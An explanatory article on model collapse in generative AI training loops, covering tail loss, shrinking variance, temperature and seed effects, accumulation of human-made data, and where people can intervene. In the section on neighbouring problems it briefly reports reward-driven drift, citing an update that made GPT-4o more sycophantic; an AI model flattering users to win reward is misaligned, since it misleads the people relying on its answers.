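# Model collapse in AI training loops and the human role in repairing it

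## What a training loop is and what counts as collapse

Model collapse is the degradation of a generative AI model over successive rounds of training on data that it or earlier models produced. In the usual example, a language model writes web pages, its successor learns partly from those pages and writes more, and a third model learns from the result. A training loop is any process in which a model's outputs become training material for the same model or a later one, and one full round (train, produce outputs, train again) is a generation. Researchers disagree about how much damage such loops do and what should count as collapse. Another practical question is whether repairing a damaged loop requires people, or whether any information from outside the loop will do, such as the results of a program that tests whether generated code runs.

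### Learning a distribution and sampling from it

A generative model starts from examples. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give the standard formulation: the examples come from an unknown probability distribution, and training adjusts the model until the distribution it defines is close to the unknown one. A distribution here is an assignment of probabilities to possible outputs. There are far too many possible texts to list, so a language model breaks the probability of a text into steps:

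p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Each x is a token, which is a word or a piece of one, and each factor is the probability of that token given the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of the tokens that came next in the examples.

The model writes by computing probabilities for the next token, drawing one at random, appending it and repeating. This process, called sampling, loses some of the rare cases that make up the tail of the distribution, such as uncommon words, obscure facts and small groups of people. If a phrase accounts for one in a million of a model's outputs, a sample of 100,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. A later model trained only on a sample without the phrase has no evidence that it exists. Developers often make this worse by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

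This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then turns such a model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on chosen example answers written by people or existing models. The model still learns by imitation, but from better material. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, a reward signal scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signal may combine several scores, such as for correctness, safety or how much users like the answer.

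Reinforcement learning is a training loop because the model trains on text it generates, though the score for that text can come from outside the model.

### How outputs return to training

The most public route is the web, where people publish AI-written pages that developers later scrape. The newest measurement of how much such text there is comes from Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language pages from the Common Crawl web archive through an AI-text detector. Of the 10,000 pages in their July 2026 sample, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Much of the web is old, though, and the share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the 2026 samples, AI text appeared on 4.6% of .org pages, about twice that share of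 .com pages, and around 1% of both .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure represents roughly five of 669 pages.

The "over a third" figure is less certain than the 10%. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, and the dated pages are not a random subset of the web. The detector also flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably false alarms. A separate study, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar number, classifying roughly 35% of newly published websites sampled from the Internet Archive as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. But both teams used detectors from the same company, Pangram, and would share its blind spots, so the agreement is a little less reassuring than it looks.

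Dolezal and colleagues also found that the AI-classified sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other sites were. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either factual errors or uniformity of style. On this evidence, a future model that trains on the web would have training data that is less varied in meaning but not measurably less accurate.

Developers still train on the recent web. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl among its sources, along with pages that the company's own crawler collected up to July 2026, the month of Pew's last sample.

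The same document describes a second route, synthetic data that a developer makes on purpose. Language models and vision-language models, including a few of Anthropic's own unreleased ones, produced some of Opus 5's training text and images. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 also lists synthetic data from other models. This is ordinary practice. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes synthetic data being used at every step, from writing prompts to labelling preferences, and judges that it "has largely won" for the example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Unlike with a scraped page, the developer knows where this text came from and can filter it accordingly.

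The third route starts in reinforcement learning. A rollout is an answer or sequence of actions that a model produces during this training. Developers typically discard rollouts after the update they were made for, as *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) notes, but they can also keep the good ones as examples for supervised fine-tuning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents that act in the physical world, gives an example. The developers improved a model by reinforcement learning, then had it write four candidate chains of reasoning for each question in a large set. They filtered the candidates and kept about a million examples. They then used these to train a fresh model from the clean pre-training checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) instead of continuing with the model that had written the examples.

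Xie and Hu put the loop into one line. The training data in round t are a mixture,

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) D₀ + λₜ pₜ

where D₀ is the human-made distribution, pₜ is the model's current distribution and λₜ is the synthetic share. At λₜ = 1 the loop is closed and nothing human-made enters. The formula leaves out selection, however. The robotics developers did not train on a plain sample from their model, they trained on what survived the filters, and that can change the outcome a good deal.

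### Early and late collapse

Most later work starts from the definition in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which reported the effect in a small language model and in simpler statistical models. It defines collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set, so that the next model learns an inaccurate picture of reality. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tail of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance.

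Early collapse is harder to notice than late collapse because average scores depend mostly on common cases. A model's average score can stay the same or even improve while its performance on rare cases falls.

### The dispute over the definition

Two works from 2026 show how widely views on collapse differ. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. Lambert calls the whole subject "an outdated worry", arguing that collapse mostly affects unfiltered loops in which a single model trains on its own output. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from different uses of the word "collapse". In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, often several in the same paper. "Error" in the table means average error on data from the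 original, human-made distribution.

| Sense of "collapse" | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic rise in error | Error climbs steeply; papers often leave "steeply" undefined |
| Any rise in error | The model does worse, by any amount, than one trained on human-made data alone |
| Unbounded error | Error grows without limit over the generations |
| Lost variety | The spread of outputs shrinks toward zero |
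| Changed scaling law | Extra training data no longer improves the model at the expected rate |
| Lost or merged modes | Whole clusters of outputs vanish or blur into each other |
| Lost tails | Rare cases disappear while common ones survive |
| Hallucinated data | The model produces things outside the original distribution |

These are different claims. A model that can no longer write Basque but still writes varied English, French and Chinese has lost part of the tail but very little variety. A model whose error rises by a tenth and then stays there has collapsed in the second sense but not the third.

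Schaeffer and colleagues describe two teams that interpreted the same graph in opposite ways. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator in a loop. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, and they called this collapse because error had risen. A year later, Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because error had stopped rising.

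A second example starts with n points drawn from a bell curve. Each round fits a new bell curve to the current points and draws n new points from it. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance of the fitted curve goes to zero with probability 1, and that its expected squared distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the loss of variety doesn't cause the growing distance. The squared distance has one part that comes from the curve's spread and another that comes from its centre. The spread's part stays bounded, because a width that shrinks to zero can only differ from the original by a limited amount. The centre's part keeps growing, because each refit shifts the centre by a small sampling error. In one dimension, with original variance σ², the centre's expected squared shift after t rounds is tσ²/n.

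*Context Collapse* (2026) shows that the expected error can diverge even though the model's parameters settle down in almost every individual run. In the bell-curve loop, the typical run narrows quickly and its centre stops moving, but a few increasingly rare runs spread out enormously and raise the average. "Unbounded error" here describes an average over many runs, and no developer trains a large model many times to take that average. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes this objection and proposes a definition for a single run, under which collapse occurs if the probability that the fitted parameters are at least some fixed distance from the true ones tends to 1 over successive generations, even in the limit of large samples. This seems closer to what a developer would want to know, although the distance between parameters does not show which outputs have disappeared.

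Schaeffer and colleagues make separate forecasts for several senses of collapse instead of arguing for one definition. They assume web-scale pre-training in which human-made data stay available as synthetic data accumulate. They expect no catastrophic or unbounded rise in error, but they do expect models to lose tails and modes, though they can't tell how many or how fast. They also think scaling laws may change. They grant that a critic could reject their assumptions, or could argue that caution is a small burden compared with the harm of a polluted web. The reassuring part of the forecast covers only error. They acknowledge that they knew of no work connecting the other senses of collapse, including the loss of tails they expect, to the way data accumulate.

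Researchers still don't agree on a definition of collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found no general definition in the field, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) treats collapse as "a spectrum of pathological behaviors".

### Three neighbouring problems

Mode collapse is a narrowing of outputs onto a few typical ones, and it can occur without a training loop. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that stories from instruction-tuned models vary substantially less in meaning than stories from their base models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that, in the Olmo 3 family of open models, the same training method reduces variety by different amounts depending on the training data.

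Catastrophic forgetting happens when a model trains on a new task and overwrites what it had learned for an old one. This can happen even when all the new data is human-made. Xie and Hu distinguish it from model collapse by its cause, which is interference between tasks rather than repeated training on generated data.

Reward-driven drift is a shift in a model's behavior toward whatever the reward signal scores highly, including behavior nobody meant to encourage. It can appear after a single update, as when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic in April 2025. It can also become part of a training loop if developers reuse the rewarded outputs as training examples.

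### Where people can act on a loop

People can supply data, judge outputs, set rewards, and diagnose and restore a model that has gone wrong.

Supplying data means bringing in material that no generative model wrote. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 mentions physical texts the company acquired and chats from users who allowed it to use them. Human-made data in the technical sense also include measurements, such as those a weather station records automatically.

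Judging outputs means deciding which ones are good enough to train on or to release. Anthropic has crowd workers choose between its models' answers, and OpenAI has experienced staff try out each new model before launch. A machine can accept or reject some kinds of output without anyone reading them, as when a compiler rejects broken code.

People set the rewards earlier, deciding what the scores should measure even if a program computes all of them. According to OpenAI, the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shapes a model's behaviour at the end of training.

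Diagnosis and restoration begin when somebody notices that a model has changed for the worse. The next step is to find the cause, then remove the data or reward responsible or roll the model back to an earlier checkpoint. People and AI systems already share this work. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. Users and employees spotted the habit, and the company's coding agent, Codex, helped compare the training outputs that exposed the reward behind it.

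## How errors build up when each model learns from the last

In the simplest training loop, each model learns only from the output of the one before it. Each generation involves drawing a finite set of examples from the current model and fitting a new model to them. Both steps introduce small errors. The next model learns these errors and adds its own.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues sort these inaccuracies into three kinds. They consider the first, statistical approximation error, the primary source of collapse. This error comes from drawing a finite number of examples, which misses some rare cases and slightly distorts the proportions of the rest. It shrinks as the sample grows and would vanish with an infinite one.

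Functional expressivity error comes from a limit on what the model can represent. An example is fitting a single bell curve to data that come from two. If the two are well separated, the fitted curve can peak in the gap between them, where there is hardly any data, and collecting more data won't help. On its own, though, this error is introduced only once, because the second generation's data do come from a single bell curve, which the next model can represent.

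Functional approximation error comes from imperfect training. Neural network training tends to favour some solutions over others, and the score it optimises may not quite match the aim of reproducing the distribution. This error would remain even with unlimited data and a model that could represent anything, and it can recur in every generation.

The three kinds of error interact. A more flexible network can represent the original distribution more closely, but it can also fit the random quirks of its training sample. If it wrongly gives a high probability to something absent from its training data, it will produce examples of it, and the next model cannot distinguish them from the rest.

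### A rare word

Finite sampling is the easiest of the three to calculate. Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of everything a model writes, and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. Each draw misses the word with probability 0.999, so the whole sample misses it with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a word is missing from the sample and the next model simply adopts the sample's frequencies, that model gives the word a probability of zero. No later sample in the loop can then contain the word.

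Chance can also make the word more common. Its expected count in the sample is exactly one, and since the count is zero 37% of the time, it must sometimes be two or more. In those runs, the next model writes the word more often than the first one did. The word's average frequency across many runs stays the same, but the share of runs in which it still exists keeps falling.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast this happens. If a word occurs c times in the original data, its chance of surviving k rounds of resampling is at least

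1 − exp(−c · gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

The number gₖ always lies between 1/k and 3/k, so the time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred at the start. A word that occurs once at the start has about a 16% chance of lasting ten rounds. The chance is about 82% for a word that occurs ten times and close to 100% for one that occurs a hundred times.

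Across a whole vocabulary, these losses add up quickly. If 1,000 different words each make up 0.1% of the text, and each round again samples 1,000 words, about 630 different words remain after one round and about 160 after ten. By then, each surviving word is on average six times as common as it was at the start. Shumailov and colleagues show that a loop like this always ends with a single word. Each word's chance of being the last one equals its original share, so a word that started at 0.1% has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing.

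Unlike in this example, real neural language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word could in principle return. In practice, a phrase with a probability of one in a trillion is effectively lost. Recovering it reliably requires a source outside the loop, but that source could be an archived copy of the original text rather than new human writing.

### A bell curve that narrows and wanders

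In the second example, each round draws 100 numbers from the previous round's bell curve and fits a new curve to them. The standard variance estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, yet the variance shrinks toward zero in almost every run.

Both facts hold because errors in the variance multiply from round to round. Suresh and colleagues write the step as

new variance = old variance × χ²₉₉ / 99

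where χ²₉₉ is a random quantity (chi-squared with 99 degrees of freedom) whose average is 99. The multiplier therefore averages 1, and it typically misses 1 by about 14% in either direction. Suppose one round comes out 14% too high and the next 14% too low. The result is 1.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.98, a loss of 2% over two rounds, even though the two errors seem to cancel. Over many rounds the typical variance shrinks by a factor of about exp(−1/99), or 1%, per generation. It is down to roughly 36% of the original after 100 generations and 0.6% after 500.

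The average variance over all runs stays at 100% of the original throughout, because the rare runs that spread out offset the runs that narrow. After 500 generations, about 6% of runs still have more variance than the original distribution.

In each round, the mean moves by a random step whose standard deviation is one tenth that of the current curve. Nothing pulls it back toward the original mean, because the new sample contains no record of it. The steps shrink as the curve narrows, and by the time the mean settles, it is typically about one original standard deviation from where it began. In the 25 runs that Suresh and colleagues plotted, the means settled at different values. A model that had collapsed in this way would give nearly the same inaccurate answer every time.

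Larger samples slow all of this down. With a million numbers per generation instead of 100, the typical variance would take about 690,000 generations to halve. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time in these simple distributions if the sample is large and the estimates are close to optimal. The tail is more vulnerable to loss than the variance, since even a huge collection of text has words that occur only once. But finite sampling alone would not ruin a whole model in a handful of generations, and the early experiments on neural networks reported damage about that fast.

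### The first experiments on text and images

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. In each generation, they fine-tuned the existing model instead of training it from scratch, citing the carbon emissions that full training would produce. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, lowered perplexity from 115 to 34.

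The researchers then cut the Wikipedia text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 tokens of its own. These continuations formed a new training set of the same size for the next generation. The researchers ran the experiment five times with different random seeds and followed the models to generation 9.

Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose by 20 to 28 points when the researchers kept none of the original data. When they kept a random 10% of it in each generation, the model got only slightly worse. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the first set-up used five passes over the data and the second used ten. Even the worst of these models, with a perplexity of around 60, still predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning.

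Later generations produced more text that the first model rated as very likely, as the narrowing bell curve would suggest, but also some text that the first model would almost never have written. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, generation 0 wrote a muddled passage on Perpendicular Revival architecture, generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 described jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

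Repetition of that kind is a common fault in language models, so the researchers tested whether it was causing the decline. When they penalised repetition, the models wrote less probable continuations, and the models trained on that text did even worse, with roughly twice the perplexity of the original runs.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024, preprint 2023), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues ran comparable loops on images. Unlike Shumailov and colleagues, they trained every generation from scratch. One loop used StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, and each new model learned only from faces produced by its predecessors. A faint cross-hatched pattern appeared in the early images, grew stronger with every generation and was obvious by the fifth. The researchers suspect that the pattern comes from the network's architecture. If so, it belongs to the second or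 third kind of error, and a larger sample would not have removed it.

A second loop used a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits. Diffusion models make images by removing noise step by step. At first the ten digits formed separate clusters. Over the generations these clusters drifted away from those of the real digits and merged, and by generation 10 nobody could read the digits. This happened even though the researchers told the model which digit to draw.

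### Small models and full replacement

These experiments show that errors can build up in real neural networks within ten generations, but they are poor guides to how fast a large commercial model would degrade. OPT-125m is tiny by current standards. WikiText-2 and the digit images are small datasets, so each generation had few examples of anything rare. Shumailov and colleagues say that the speed depends on the details of each problem and that complete collapse may not occur.

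Size alone may not protect a model, however. Xie and Hu cite work in which larger models amplified the effect. More data reduces the error from finite sampling, but it doesn't correct a bias that the architecture or training procedure introduces in every round.

Full replacement is the more artificial assumption, because developers who collect new web pages don't usually delete the old ones. In the OPT-125m runs, keeping even a small share of human-made data seemed to make a large difference. Even the runs that trained on no original data still received human-written prompts, because every generation continued text from the original Wikipedia blocks. A model that had to invent its own prompts might have declined faster.

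The researchers also trained on the models' output without filtering it. In the text experiment, they used a passage about blue-tailed jackrabbits as an example of writing on church architecture, though a fairly simple check could have removed it.

### Choosing likely or attractive outputs

Much of the speed of collapse comes from how people generate the training text. Most systems favour likely outputs instead of sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities, because likely outputs tend to read better. This removes part of the tail of rare outputs before any sampling error occurs.

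The most common control is temperature, T. It replaces each token's probability pᵢ with

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a sampling temperature of T = 1, word probabilities don't change from one model to the next. Suppose a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%. At T = 0.7, the less likely word appears only 4.2% of the time. If the next model learns that frequency perfectly and also writes at 0.7, the word falls to 1.1%, and one round later it is below 0.2%. This decline occurs even without sampling or training error. Using temperature T for k rounds has the same effect as using Tᵏ once, so a mild setting becomes severe when repeated.

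A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal in each round, the reverse of what happens below 1. In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) prove that unless enough outside data enter in each round, any temperature setting that changes the distribution makes the loop degenerate. The loop ends up producing either a small set of outputs or a large set that are all equally likely.

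*Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) measures how errors build up in a small LSTM, an older type of language model. At a temperature of 1, the training loop was close to harmless, but at 0.7 the model's error on held-out text grew about 90 times faster per generation.

Other methods cut off the tail by giving some tokens a probability of exactly zero, as in the example of the lost word. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%. Greedy decoding always takes the single most likely token. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable one at the end.

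Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared the methods directly in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on WikiText-2, then trained each later generation on continuations written by the previous one, up to generation 9. At generation 0, perplexity was about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2. The variety score in the table falls when text repeats itself, and human text scores 89.

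| Method | SmolLM2 perplexity, generation 9 | GPT-2 perplexity, generation 9 | SmolLM2 variety, generations 0 → 9 | GPT-2 variety, generations 0 → 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 90 | 83 | 7 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Beam search | 89 | 78 | 7 → 3 | 17 → 11 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 24 | 45 | 83 → 24 | 88 → 25 |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 22 | 49 | 87 → 47 | 92 → 87 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 50 | 19 | 48 | 83 → 57 | 85 → 70 |
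| Unmodified sampling | 15 | 59 | 91 → 92 | 95 → 100 |

The best-known language-model experiment, on OPT-125m, used beam search to generate text. Drayson and colleagues dropped beam search from their later tests because developers rarely use it for open-ended writing, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it. For SmolLM2, switching from beam search to unmodified sampling almost eliminated the rise in perplexity. Much of the damage in the OPT-125m experiment may therefore come from beam search.

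The GPT-2 results complicate this conclusion. Among the methods that sample at random, unmodified sampling gave GPT-2 the worst perplexity. Its variety score rose above the human level, but its text no longer resembled human writing, because the score does not distinguish rich text from random text. The likely explanation is that a weaker model puts too much probability on nonsense, which unmodified sampling passes on to the next generation. The other methods cut out the nonsense along with the legitimate rare cases.

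Alemohammad and colleagues found the same trade-off in images. Image generators have settings that produce more typical, better-looking pictures, and people get a similar result when they publish only their favourites. With such a setting, the faces kept their quality over five generations but lost variety faster than without it. The digits stayed legible but converged toward a single version of each numeral.

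Suppose each round fits a bell curve to its data, then draws the next round's data from a curve with only 70% of the fitted variance. After ten rounds, less than 3% of the original variance is left, however large the samples are. If each round instead drew 100 unbiased samples, about 90% would typically remain. The center of the narrower curve also drifts less, which is why quality can hold up while variety disappears.

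### Reused random numbers

Some of the fast collapse in experiments comes from the way researchers set random seeds. A program that samples text needs random numbers, and researchers often fix the seed that starts the random number generator so that others can repeat their work. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines the effect of this in vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the one whose probability is largest relative to its number. If a researcher sets one seed for a batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same random numbers at the same steps, so tokens that happen to get favourable numbers turn up at the same position in many unrelated texts.

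Training on those texts makes the favoured tokens more likely. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same tokens get the same favourable numbers and are chosen by a larger margin. Liu and Han ran this loop for three generations on StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. With the seed fixed at 42, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15%. The share stayed at about 95% when they changed the shared seed in each generation, and above 99% when they gave each prompt its own seed.

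Seven models from five families lost variety in this way with the repeated seed, and all seven kept it when each prompt had its own seed. Liu and Han also found signs of the problem in data released from a peer-reviewed collapse experiment on a much larger model, Gemma-2-27B. A repeated seed can't account for the OPT-125m results, because that experiment used beam search, which doesn't use random numbers.

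Using separate seeds made collapse rarer in these tests but didn't eliminate it. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, in line with the theory. The other three became incoherent within three generations, even though their share of unique word sequences stayed high. Sampling error like that in the bell-curve example builds up too slowly to explain this, so training error or the generation settings are more likely causes.

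### From new images to copies

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, describe a form of collapse in diffusion models that the bell curve example does not show. They agree that variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, but point out that the quality and diversity of images still fall quickly. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, starting with sets of 1,024 to 32,768 images. Each later model trained from scratch on its predecessor's output alone.

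To detect copying, researchers measured the average distance between each generated image and the most similar image in that model's training set. When the process started from 32,768 photographs, the first models produced new images that did not closely resemble any of their training examples. The average distance then fell almost exponentially, and after several generations the models could only reproduce images they had trained on. Larger starting sets delayed this change, while a model that started with 1,024 images was already copying in the first generation.

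The number of training images was the same in every generation, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues attribute the change to a fall in entropy, which measures how spread out and unpredictable the data are. The generated images formed many tight clusters. A set of near-duplicates contains less information than a varied set of the same size, so it is easier to memorise, and a model that memorises produces still more near-duplicates.

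Across all starting sizes and generations, the entropy of the training set had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the copying measure. Some of that correlation is expected, because both quantities depend on distances between neighbouring images. After the first generation, the images that models copy are synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show that late models reproduce the original photographs.

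Variance was much less closely linked to copying. The clusters stayed scattered over roughly the same range, so the overall spread of the images changed little while the space between the clusters emptied.

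## How much human-made data keeps a loop stable

Most of the loops that collapsed within ten generations used a policy called replacement, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Under a second policy, accumulation, each model trains on the original data plus all earlier models' output. A third policy also keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size, since a developer's computing budget may not grow as fast as the data.

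If each model generates as much text as the original dataset contained, then by the twentieth generation original text makes up none of the training data under replacement and 5% under the other two policies. That share keeps shrinking as the loop continues, but it still makes a large difference.

### Why old data limit the error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the effect for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from T examples with d inputs each, and the answers contain random noise of variance σ². The model then writes new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. The first model's expected error is

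E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had already shown that under replacement the nth model's error is n · E₁. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that under accumulation it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E₁

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 20 generations, the error is 20 times the first model's under replacement and about 1.6 times under accumulation.

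Under replacement, each model retains all the noise from earlier models and adds its own in full. Under accumulation, the nth batch is 1/n of the training data, so its noise shifts the weights by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain part of the benefit. To separate the two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a loop in which the nth model trains on n batches, all newly written by the model before it. The error then grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, reaching 3.6 times E₁ after 20 generations. It has no upper limit, but it takes about a million generations to reach 14 times E₁.

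A purely synthetic sample can limit the error if it grows even faster. With n² batches in generation n, the sum is again 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, but the twentieth model would need 400 batches. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* finds that such samples must grow faster when the training method is biased. So a closed loop can in theory stay accurate without retained human-made data, but the samples would soon become too large to be practical.

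### Stories, molecules and faces

The regression result carried over fairly well to small neural networks. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained four language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original, and they then trained the next model from scratch. When the new data replaced the old, the error rose for every model size and at both temperatures they tried, 0.3 and 1.0. When they added the new data to the old, the error stayed level or fell. Using larger synthetic datasets without the original stories slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, which is consistent with the theory.

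GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data that stabilised this loop were not human-made, although both models had learned from human writing. In this experiment, it was enough that the data came from outside the loop and stayed the same between generations.

In a second test, a diffusion model learned the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules from 40,000 examples. Its error stayed roughly constant over eight generations when synthetic shapes were added to the earlier data. When synthetic shapes replaced the earlier data, nearly all the increase in error came in the first generation trained on them.

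Accumulation worked less well in the third test, in which the researchers trained variational autoencoders on photographs of faces. These models compress images into short codes and learn to generate new images from such codes. Accumulation slowed the rise in error considerably but did not stop it. Later models still produced both male and female faces but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses and accessories. By the definition based on lost tails, this is early collapse, even though every original photograph was still in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which a different image generator, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated fast despite accumulation.

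Accumulation doesn't protect every kind of model in theory either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs distributions for which a loop collapses after very few generations even if the original data stay in the training set. The number of generations before collapse can grow as slowly as log log n, where n is the sample size. For a sample size of one billion, that is about 3, up to a constant factor. The distributions are artificial, and no one would choose them to model text, but they show that the guarantee depends on assumptions about the model that nobody has verified for a large neural network.

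### Training on a fixed-size sample

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested accumulation in three settings that earlier researchers had used to demonstrate collapse. One was the bell-curve loop. Under accumulation, with n points per generation and an original variance of σ², they proved that the average variance approaches

σ² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

and that the mean's expected squared distance from the original approaches σ² minus that amount. With 100 points per generation, the average variance settles at 98.4% of the original. The mean's squared error settles at 1.64% of σ², against 1% after the first fit, so the factor of π²/6 turns up here too. Under replacement it would reach 100% of σ² after 100 generations.

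An average variance close to 100% doesn't by itself show that a loop is stable, because replacement also preserves the average while the variance in a typical run shrinks toward zero. Under accumulation, the variance in a typical run levels off too, because each new batch has less weight than the last. With 100 points per generation, the variance in a single run usually ends up within about 20% of its starting value.

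The second setting was kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each data point and adds up the bumps. Accumulating synthetic data sometimes gave a lower error than the original data alone, because it filled gaps between points. In the third setting, the researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. Error rose when new data replaced the old and stayed under control when the data accumulated.

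Kazdan and colleagues then tested the fixed-size sample in these three settings and two more, linear regression and pre-training on TinyStories. Its error always fell between those of the other two policies. They report "slow and gradual" long-run degradation in the abstract, but say in the body of the paper that the error typically levels off.

A simple calculation supports the idea that error levels off, at least in easy cases. Suppose the model only has to estimate an average, and the spread of the data is already known. Each new batch shifts the archive's average less than the one before, so the average settles down. Drawing a sample from the archive adds roughly one more round of sampling noise, but this noise doesn't build up. The table compares the policies for this case, with the first model's error set to 1.

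| Training data for generation n | Error after 20 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| One new synthetic batch (replacement) | 20 | Grows in proportion to n |
| n new synthetic batches | 3.6 | Grows very slowly, without limit |
| One batch sampled from the whole archive | 2.8 | Levels off near 2.9 |
| The whole archive (accumulation) | 1.6 | Levels off at 1.64 |

### When more data stop helping

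*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025), by some of the researchers who analysed replacement, reports a much less comforting result for mixtures. It proves that larger and larger training sets can fail to improve a model even if only one training example in 1,000 is synthetic.

Their setting is again regression. Most of the answers in the training data follow the true rule, and the rest follow a slightly wrong rule that an earlier model learned. A model trained on the mixture learns a compromise between the two. If a share p of the examples is synthetic, the compromise is off by p times the gap between the rules. The preprint, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), gives the error in a simple case as

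error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the total number of examples and c² is the squared gap. The first term is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as n grows. The second term doesn't contain n at all, so it sets a floor that extra data of the same mixture can't lower.

Dohmatob and colleagues find that larger models can make model collapse worse. Beyond the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly, greater size may reduce the damage but doesn't remove it. Experiments on language models and image networks agreed with their theory. Mixing human-made and model-generated data over several rounds restored the benefit of extra data, but the models were still worse than those trained on the human-made part alone.

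The floor is proportional to the square of p, so how much it matters depends heavily on p. Suppose σ² and c² both equal 1. If one example in 1,000 is synthetic, the floor is one millionth, and the sampling error doesn't fall to that level until there are a million examples per input, so a developer could go a long time without noticing the floor. If the share is 10%, which is about what Pew found for AI-written pages in its July 2026 sample, the floor is one hundredth, and the sampling error reaches it at 100 examples per input. The result for one in 1,000 correctly describes the limit, but readers could easily mistake it for a measure of how much damage such a small share does.

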